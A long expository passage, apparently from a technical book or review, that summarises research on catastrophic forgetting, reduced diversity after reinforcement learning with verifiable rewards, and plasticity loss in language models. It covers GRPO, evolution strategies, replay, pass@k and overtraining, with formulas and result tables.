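The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model finished answers and raises the probability of every token in them. On-policy reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and adjusts it according to the reward they earn. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, collects several answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

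advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained models on one task at a time and tested them on others. The tasks were IFEval (following instructions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), and Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle). The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the rest, in percentage points, with negative losses indicating improvement.

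| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

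To find the cause, the researchers removed parts of GRPO. Dropping its penalty for departing from the original model made little difference in most cases. A simpler algorithm without the advantage formula learned less but also forgot little. GRPO seemed to limit forgetting because its training data were on-policy. Supervised fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting when the original model wrote all the answers in advance, but little or none when the model being trained wrote new answers before each pass through the prompts.

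Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. A task usually has many acceptable answers, and on-policy learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose any even digit is correct, and the model gives 2 with probability 40%, 4 with probability 10%, and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning could reach 98% accuracy by raising the probabilities of both even answers in proportion, to 78.4% and 19.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always answer 4 might reach the same accuracy with 4 at 97% and 2 at 1%. The KL divergence from the original model, calculated as in the penalty on stored states for game agents, is about 1.3 after reinforcement learning and 2.9 after supervised fine-tuning.

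The researchers tested this idea on small networks that had learned to recognize clothing and then learned to classify digits as odd or even. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the networks forgot about clothing, while the total change in the weights explained only 34%. They then calculated which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the answers a model learns matter more than the algorithm used to train it.

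In language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. This makes it a useful predictor, but Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

### Tuning supervised fine-tuning to forget less

The learning rate and batch size may explain much of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated the experiment in which supervised fine-tuning on MMLU had lowered Llama's score on other tasks by 38.5 points. With different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on MMLU with essentially no loss of other abilities. In another test, on choosing software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on older tasks.

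Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate, but the model did not reach the same score on the new task. Smaller batches may help because they give the model more updates in each pass through the data.

Joshi and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes an answer and is guided token by token by a slowly changing copy of itself that is given the correct answer. When the researchers chose settings that balanced learning against forgetting, the two methods did about equally well on science questions and tool use, but self-distillation did clearly better on bar exam questions. Among settings that lowered scores elsewhere by no more than 3 points, it gained 18.5 points on those questions, compared with 7.3 for supervised fine-tuning. It also worked across a wider range of learning rates.

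On-policy data therefore make forgetting easier to avoid but are not essential. The dispute is unsettled, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried dozens of settings for each method and still found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat those experiments.

Joshi and colleagues measured how far the weights moved and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not. This is some evidence against an explanation that Luo and colleagues' results might suggest, that a lower learning rate helps by reducing drift in the weights.

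### Evolution strategies and large weight changes

Evolution strategies train a model without calculating gradients, much as POET trained its walkers. At each step, the algorithm scores *N* copies of the model, each with different random noise added to its weights, and then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (*z* × noise),

where *z* is a copy's score relative to the others and α is the step size. This takes less memory than gradient descent, which makes it attractive for models that keep learning after release.

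In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO. They used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 Countdown puzzles and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evolution strategies reached 53.0% on Countdown, close to GRPO's 56.4%. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO, but under evolution strategies it kept falling after the Countdown score had almost stopped rising at about 200 updates, and dropped to about 10% below its best level.

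After 500 updates, evolution strategies had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as GRPO had. They changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 95% almost unchanged. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes. But they tested older skills only with HellaSwag, which they acknowledge cannot capture everything the model may have lost.

Two later studies suggest that the forgetting is less general. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies clearly damaged earlier tasks with 300 updates per task, but not with 100. With 100 updates, they still lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On IFEval, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

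Evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, but most of this movement was random. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for the distance that noise alone would produce in *T* updates of a model with *d* weights:

distance = α × √(*d* × *T* ÷ *N*).

With α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and *d* of about 4 billion, the predicted distance is 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. As in the grammar network, noise moves the weights by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of steps. Using more copies per update would reduce the noise, and stopping once the new task is learned would limit how much of it accumulates.

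Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found even less forgetting. Across four models, evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. Training one model on mathematics raised its average accuracy on four unrelated tests from 42.9% to 44.0% with evolution strategies and to 45.6% with GRPO. There were exceptions, such as a small model whose accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 27.6% to 24.9%, but GRPO caused almost the same loss.

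The researchers also reset most of the changed weights to their original values, choosing the 78% to 93% that had changed least. The models kept most of their gains on the trained task. A model's weights can therefore change a lot without much change in what the model can do.

The sparsity of GRPO's changes may not protect older skills either. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity to the 16-bit number format used in training, which rounds very small updates to zero. With a 32-bit format, it disappeared but performance was the same.

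Ba and colleagues think Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted its small training set. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 examples per task, and the damage to performance on earlier tasks depended heavily on the number of updates. Evolution strategies probably carry a greater risk of forgetting than GRPO when training continues for too long, but forgetting is not inevitable.

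### Replay and the limits of capacity

Replay would normally require the original training data, which developers of fine-tuned models often do not have. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that the model can generate a substitute. Before fine-tuning, they save a frozen copy and have it write text from nothing but a start marker. They then minimize

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × difference from the frozen copy on its own text,

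where the difference is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. This is the same kind of penalty that preserved game agents' skills in states they no longer visited.

In a small test, a network learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. It completely forgot earlier tasks without replay and forgot nothing with it. In a larger test, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Replay almost eliminated the resulting drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

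How the model is trained on the replayed text also matters. When the researchers substituted text from another developer's training data, training the model to match the frozen copy's predictions on it worked well. Ordinary next-token training on the same text made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model was learning another new kind of text.

Self-generated replay does little to protect a skill if developers save the frozen copy after an earlier round of fine-tuning has suppressed that skill. The copy will rarely use the skill in the text it generates for replay.

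Replay cannot prevent forgetting when the model has no room for new information. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of this size on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish. When they then fine-tuned it on Spanish, any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. An identical model with much less pre-training could improve its Spanish without losing English. Among models of different sizes with equal pre-training performance, the larger ones forgot less.

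McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the first set of sums it learned even though it had room for both sets. The overtrained model lacked that room, and no training method can fit more into a network than it can hold. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and training history instead of measuring it. Joshi and colleagues found that forgetting in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters depended on training settings, so a lack of capacity is probably not the usual cause at that scale.

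Replay also let models learn quickly at a high learning rate and still forget little. Lowering the rate reduced forgetting too, but halving it doubled the number of training steps.

### How to tell suppression from erosion

Testing only what a model writes cannot show whether fine-tuning has suppressed an ability or eroded it. The difference matters for safety training, because a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the representations behind it, and a little retraining could bring the behaviour back. To distinguish suppression from erosion, an evaluation needs at least three other measurements.

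The simplest check is whether the model can still understand material it no longer produces. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the bilingual model French passages and asking for English continuations. Multiple-choice questions can serve a similar purpose. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the losses were on tests that required writing code, solutions or other free text, while multiple-choice scores were comparatively stable. This suggests the models had more trouble producing valid answers than recalling what they knew. But the two kinds of test mostly covered different abilities, so the researchers propose testing the same ability in both ways.

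For the second measurement, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read hidden symbols from the network's activations on sentences with kept rules, then tested it on sentences with deleted rules. Its high accuracy showed that the network still represented both kinds of sentence in the same way. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a classifier can fail to read information that is still present. This happened with Pi0, where a similar classifier could read the information only after researchers retrained the classifier under the new conditions.

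The third is the speed of relearning, compared with a fresh learner that never had the skill. Suppression that deepens over time also slows relearning, so this speed doesn't measure erosion alone. In the grammar network, relearning took longer as continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, even while the representations were intact. Measuring representations and relearning speed at several points during fine-tuning can separate erosion from suppression.

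## Reasoning models that solve a narrower range of problems after reinforcement learning

On-policy reinforcement learning did little damage to unrelated skills when researchers used it to teach language models a single task. Within the trained task, however, a model may stop solving problems that it used to solve once in a while. Average scores can miss this loss because the model may also become more reliable on problems it often solved before.

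Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks them by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. A correct solution typically gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and an algorithm such as GRPO then makes the correct solutions more likely.

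### One attempt or many

The usual measure of a model's range is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is the average over all its problems. Since *p* is unknown, researchers generate *n* solutions, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of *k* would include at least one of them:

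estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%.

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
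| After training | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the original is better with four or more.

GRPO often gets no training signal from a problem like B. With eight attempts per problem, the model fails B every time in about 85% of groups. All eight rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and B does not affect the update. Problem A almost always produces both successes and failures, so training on A keeps changing weights that B may also depend on.

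### Fewer solvable problems than before

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

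Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the original missed.

The researchers also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

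| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in another Qwen model. Between that model's 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping these runs early would have avoided much of the narrowing with little loss in pass@1.

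Yue and colleagues also concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' solutions. The original model assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained one, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its pass@k well above the original's.

### Could the lost problems have been lucky guesses?

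In mathematics, the checker grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If training makes a model's answers less varied, the model will get fewer problems right by chance, so pass@k could fall even if the model had lost no real ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school-level problems, the original model solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the original model had valid reasoning for five of six clear cases and the trained model for four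 of six. The models also solved a narrower range of programming problems after training, and programming tests are almost impossible to pass by luck. Guessing probably explains some of the original models' success at high *k*, but not most of it.

Some of the improvement in pass@1 may also be superficial, because RLVR partly teaches a model to put its answer in the form the checker accepts. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave credit for a correct answer in any marked box, the original model's scores rose on every benchmark.

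### How learning one problem damages another

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, traced the narrowing to interference between problems. Suppose the model updates its weights on one solution. For a small learning rate η, the effect on a solution to another problem is approximately

change in its log-probability = η × *K* × *A*,

where *A* is the advantage of the solution used for the update, and *K* is the dot product of the two solutions' gradients. If the first solution was correct and *K* is negative, reinforcing it makes the other one less likely.

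Calculating *K* for a large model takes too much computation, so the researchers directly measured how updates changed the probability of correct solutions. Before training, they had the original model write four solutions each to problems from the training set, and they tracked the correct ones. As training continued, updates increasingly reduced the probability of these solutions. Across pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of the model), stronger interference went with a larger fall in pass@128 on all four benchmarks. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if interference caused the narrowing.

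On-policy training also widens the gap between common and rare correct solutions, because the model produces and reinforces the common ones more often. Nguyen, La and colleagues call this "winner-take-all". Their Qwen models, which could solve problems either in words or by writing code, showed what a biologist would call antagonistic pleiotropy. Words worked better on the training problems, so the models gradually abandoned code, although code had been more accurate on Minerva.

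Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most likely next token. It also changes the KL penalty for departing from the original model. The usual penalty weights each solution by its current probability, so solutions that have become very unlikely hardly count. SELF uses the original probability instead, like the penalty that protected game agents' skills in unvisited states. If a solution's probability falls from 0.02 to 0.0001, the drop adds about 0.1 to SELF's penalty and almost nothing to the usual one.

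The researchers tested three models on four mathematical benchmarks. With the largest numbers of attempts, GRPO did worse than the original model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. SELF beat GRPO in all 12 and the original in nine, and its pass@1 was usually close to GRPO's. On Minerva, for example, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. SELF raised pass@1 to 30.4% and pass@256 to 71.7%.

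Protecting only the problems a model rarely solves may be enough to prevent this narrowing. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems models could no longer solve after GRPO were mostly ones they had rarely solved before, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems preserved the rare correct solutions.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

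entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39 nats. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. RLVR tends to lower entropy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls a fall to a very low level entropy collapse. The model's attempts at a problem then become so similar that they often all succeed or all fail, which gives GRPO no training signal.

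Yue and colleagues tested whether low entropy explained the narrowing. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's, so low entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Raising the temperature also makes tokens that don't help solve the problem more common.

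Developers can also add an exploration bonus, a reward for higher entropy, during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that an adjustable bonus and a KL penalty each slowed entropy collapse in long runs. A bonus applied from the start can stop a model from exploiting good solutions it has just found. In *Long-MDR* (2026), developers wait for a collapse, return to the last checkpoint before it, and resume training with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.

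### Training that extended what models could solve

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) recounts a 2025 argument by Mingjie Liu and colleagues that much longer training, which they called ProRL, let models solve problems the original models could not solve even with many attempts. More varied tasks can help too. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined existing problems into new ones, and training on them raised pass@k in models of several sizes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that the programming model's average and best-of-several scores rose together throughout training on a large set of coding tasks.

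Longer training does not always widen a model's range. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of mathematics problems, using only the easy ones, only the hard ones, or all of them. After 512 steps, pass@128 on olympiad problems fell from the original model's 68.8% to 66.4% with easy problems and 67.9% with all of them, but rose to 69.9% with hard ones.

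As training on hard problems continued to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more problems that the original model could not. But it forgot so many easier ones that its overall pass@128 fell. The same training can therefore raise pass@k on a benchmark the original model mostly fails and lower it on one the original mostly solves. This may explain why ProRL's gains were clearest on unfamiliar tasks.

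Chen, Zheng and colleagues found gains and losses together even in standard training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early on, but a larger number of solvable problems were lost. Their explanation starts from how much a small increase in *p* raises pass@k:

slope = *k*(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹.

The slope of pass@256 with respect to *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is about 198 when *p* is 0.001 and practically zero when *p* is 1/8. If the model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, more training on that problem will therefore probably raise pass@256 very little, yet most updates in standard training come from such problems.

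When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. These updates made the failed solutions less likely, since there were no successes to reinforce. A refined version of the method, which weights each problem by its expected slope, matched or exceeded the original model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained this way solved 19 of 30 problems, compared with 16 for the original and 14 after GRPO. The researchers acknowledge that their method gives up some pass@1.

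### Whether the training adds abilities

Researchers disagree partly because they interpret the same measurement differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model across 13 checkpoints. Its pass@1 on school-level problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but others would count a rise in pass@256 as a wider range. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers could detect reasoning errors from the model's activations about equally well at every checkpoint. By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and clearly active by the end.

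A model can also gain what amounts to a new ability by using its old skills better. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem about one time in three. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities in this way, by improving simple steps until the model can combine them.

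A model may need to have practiced combining steps before reinforcement learning can help it solve longer problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers taught models to solve small algebra problems and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. A model that had already seen two-part chains improved substantially, while one that had learned only the separate skills did not improve.

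The evidence does not support a fixed limit on the problems a model can learn to solve through reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues restricted their conclusion to current methods and suggested that larger-scale training and better exploration could overcome the limit they found. Several later methods have raised pass@k above the original model's. Today's leading models also solve problems far too hard for the 2025 models in these experiments, but developers have changed model size, pre-training and reinforcement learning together, so this progress does not show how much RLVR contributed.

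### Whether the lost problems come back

No study seems to have retrained a narrowed model on the problems it can no longer solve and compared its progress with the original model's. We therefore have no savings ratio for these losses and no direct evidence on whether they are specialization traps.

Recovery through further on-policy training will probably be slow because, as Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, a model that never produces a correct solution has no success to reinforce. They collected successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the original models on them, either in their original order or shuffled. For one Qwen model, pass@64 in mathematics was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with shuffling. The data were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. Replaying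 earlier successes during ordered training recovered 7.2 points of the 7.5-point gap.

Old checkpoints can also supply lost solutions. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a Qwen model answered 39.7% of olympiad problems correctly at the end of GRPO training, but that at least one checkpoint had answered 58.7% correctly when each problem was counted across all checkpoints. Each checkpoint had only one attempt at each problem, so the final model might still have solved some of the missing problems with more attempts. But spreading 64 attempts over eight checkpoints, instead of using only the last, added more than 19 percentage points to the share of AIME problems solved. Like an archive of policies, this makes old solutions available but doesn't show that the final model could relearn them.

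The closest test of retraining involved a different kind of narrowing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for confidence instead of correctness, and its solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer. They then retrained it with 40 steps of GRPO using checked answers. When the retraining followed 50 steps of confidence training, the model recovered to 15.1% on programming problems, close to the 15.4% that the original model reached with GRPO alone. When it followed 105 steps, the model recovered only to 12.0%, though with another measure of confidence it reached 14.8% and was still improving. The original model had about 100 steps of GRPO, so the shorter retraining may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers also measured average accuracy, not whether the model could again solve particular problems.

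RLVR can fail if a model has already narrowed before it begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) gave copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model between 1 and 5.8 passes of supervised training on programming solutions. All the copies could then solve about 90% to 93% of test problems within 64 attempts, but those with more supervised training had lower entropy. During identical GRPO training, the copy with the least supervised training reached a peak of 81% of problems solved within 10 attempts, while the copy with the most reached only 48%. Neither a KL penalty nor softer training targets fixed the second copy's poor performance. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed no such decline, probably because it succeeded often enough for most groups of attempts to contain both successes and failures.

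## Language models whose earlier training makes later training harder

Extra supervised training left Aphale and Liu's Qwen model less able to benefit from reinforcement learning. A language model may start to lose its ability to learn even earlier, during pre-training. This loss is easy to miss because developers usually judge a pre-trained model by how well it predicts text, not by how fast it could learn something new.

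### Eight languages in rotation

In *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues at the AI company Zyphra looked for this loss in transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model learned to predict text in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with English. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese was always new to the model.

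The researchers measured learning speed by the area under the loss curve, recording the copy's loss on unseen text at fixed intervals during the Vietnamese training. This area is proportional to the average loss over the run, so a faster learner has a smaller area. Suppose one model's loss is 4.0, 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4 at four points, and another's is 4.0, 3.2, 2.7 and 2.4. Both end at the same loss, but their averages are 3.0 and 3.075, so the second model's area is 2.5% larger. The researchers reported each area as a percentage change from the same model's area after its first cycle.

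In most models the area shrank at first, because knowing several languages helps in learning another, but it eventually grew in all of them. The smallest model got worse from the first cycle on, while the 83-million-parameter model kept improving until its seventh.

| Parameters (millions) | Languages learned before decline, counting repeats | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 |
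| 27 | 16 | 80 |
| 39 | 18 | 90 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 |

The changes in area were small. The 53-million-parameter model's best area was about 0.5% below its first value, and the largest model's best was more than 1.5% below. The 27-million-parameter model had lost all of its early gain after 320 billion tokens. For comparison, the areas of small models trained on only one language before Vietnamese differed by up to 2% depending on the language.

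A small change in area can mean a noticeable delay. For example, if loss is inversely proportional to the tenth root of the number of tokens, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 10% more tokens to catch up.

### What the trend implies for larger models

The decline came later in larger models, but the delay appeared to grow more slowly than model size. The researchers fitted the formula

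*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent individual tokens, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token stages before learning starts to get worse. Doubling *P* multiplies *T* by about 1.8. The formula puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters, 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, and about 540 trillion for one with a trillion. Some smaller models may already be past this point. Llama-3-8B, for instance, trained on 15 trillion tokens.

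The trillion-parameter figure comes from applying the formula to a model about 3,000 times as large as any tested. It assumes that the trend continues, that frontier models have similar architectures and training settings, and that a rotation of languages is a fair substitute for their training data. The exponent is also uncertain within the tested range. With only eight models, its standard error is about 0.10, which is too large to rule out a delay proportional to size.

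The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three still eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Switching between languages was therefore not necessary for the decline, just as the simulated ant had stopped walking even on a floor that never changed. The 27-million-parameter model lost its early gain after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Part of that difference may arise because the baseline test came after 5 billion tokens with the mixture but after 40 billion with alternating languages.

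No single internal measurement explained the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-parameter model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even as its learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average size of the weights fell for 12 cycles as learning got worse. Some attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a transformer draws on, began to weight all tokens almost equally or concentrate on very few, but these changes did not match the timing of the decline either.

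### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Its developers had published copies from different points in pre-training, so Springer and colleagues could fine-tune each copy on the same data. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pre-training continued to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token copy, and about 2% lower on a science test. It performed about as well as a copy pre-trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

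The researchers saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Both findings are compatible with the onsets Zyphra's formula predicts, although OLMo's pre-training did not rotate through languages.

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their weights. They pre-trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pre-training. At first, pre-training improved the models faster than their sensitivity grew, so even the noisy versions got better. Beyond a certain point, more pre-training made the noisy versions worse.

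A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives later noise something new to disturb. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has width *d*, then

change in the noisy network's loss ≈ 2*d*γ²σ − σ².

If 2*d*γ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the noisy network's loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Long pre-training adds more and more weak patterns, and for each one, the disturbance can add more loss than learning the pattern removed.

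Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had much the same effect as noise. A lower rate reduced the damage but could also keep a model from learning the new task well. Even when the researchers chose the best rate for each new task, very long pre-training led to worse results on two of the six. It also made models worse at predicting ordinary text after fine-tuning on four of the six. This is forgetting, which Zyphra's test did not measure.

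### The learning rate at the end of pre-training

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and this may make models more sensitive to later training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, explain this by sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. As in Prakash and colleagues' formula, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the curvature. If ηλ exceeds 2, that factor is below −1 and the error grows, so training cannot settle where the curvature is above 2/η. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold. The weights can then move into regions of much higher curvature, where a small later change to them does more damage.

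The argument holds exactly only for plain gradient descent on a simple loss surface, but its predictions matched the behavior of large models. In SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. SmolLM3 checkpoints saved after the rate began to fall also forgot much more during fine-tuning than earlier ones.

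Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The number of tokens probably matters too, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the models with more pre-training were still more sensitive.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as more prone to learn new things and to forget old ones, which is almost the opposite of plasticity loss. Their results can still be consistent with those of Prakash and colleagues, because the curvature was measured on different data. Prakash and colleagues measured it on the new task, where a flat loss surface slows learning. The sharpness that rose in SmolLM3 and Apertus was measured on pre-training data, where a steep loss surface makes old abilities fragile.

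### Pre-training with later training in mind

If sharpness causes the damage, pre-training that avoids steep valleys should reduce it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from the approximation

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction.

They tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights slightly in a direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This steers training away from weights where a small change would raise the loss a lot. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, SAM reduced forgetting by 80% at the same level of performance on the new data. Using a higher learning rate during pre-training and lowering it over a shorter period at the end also helped, even when these changes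 made the pre-trained model slightly worse.

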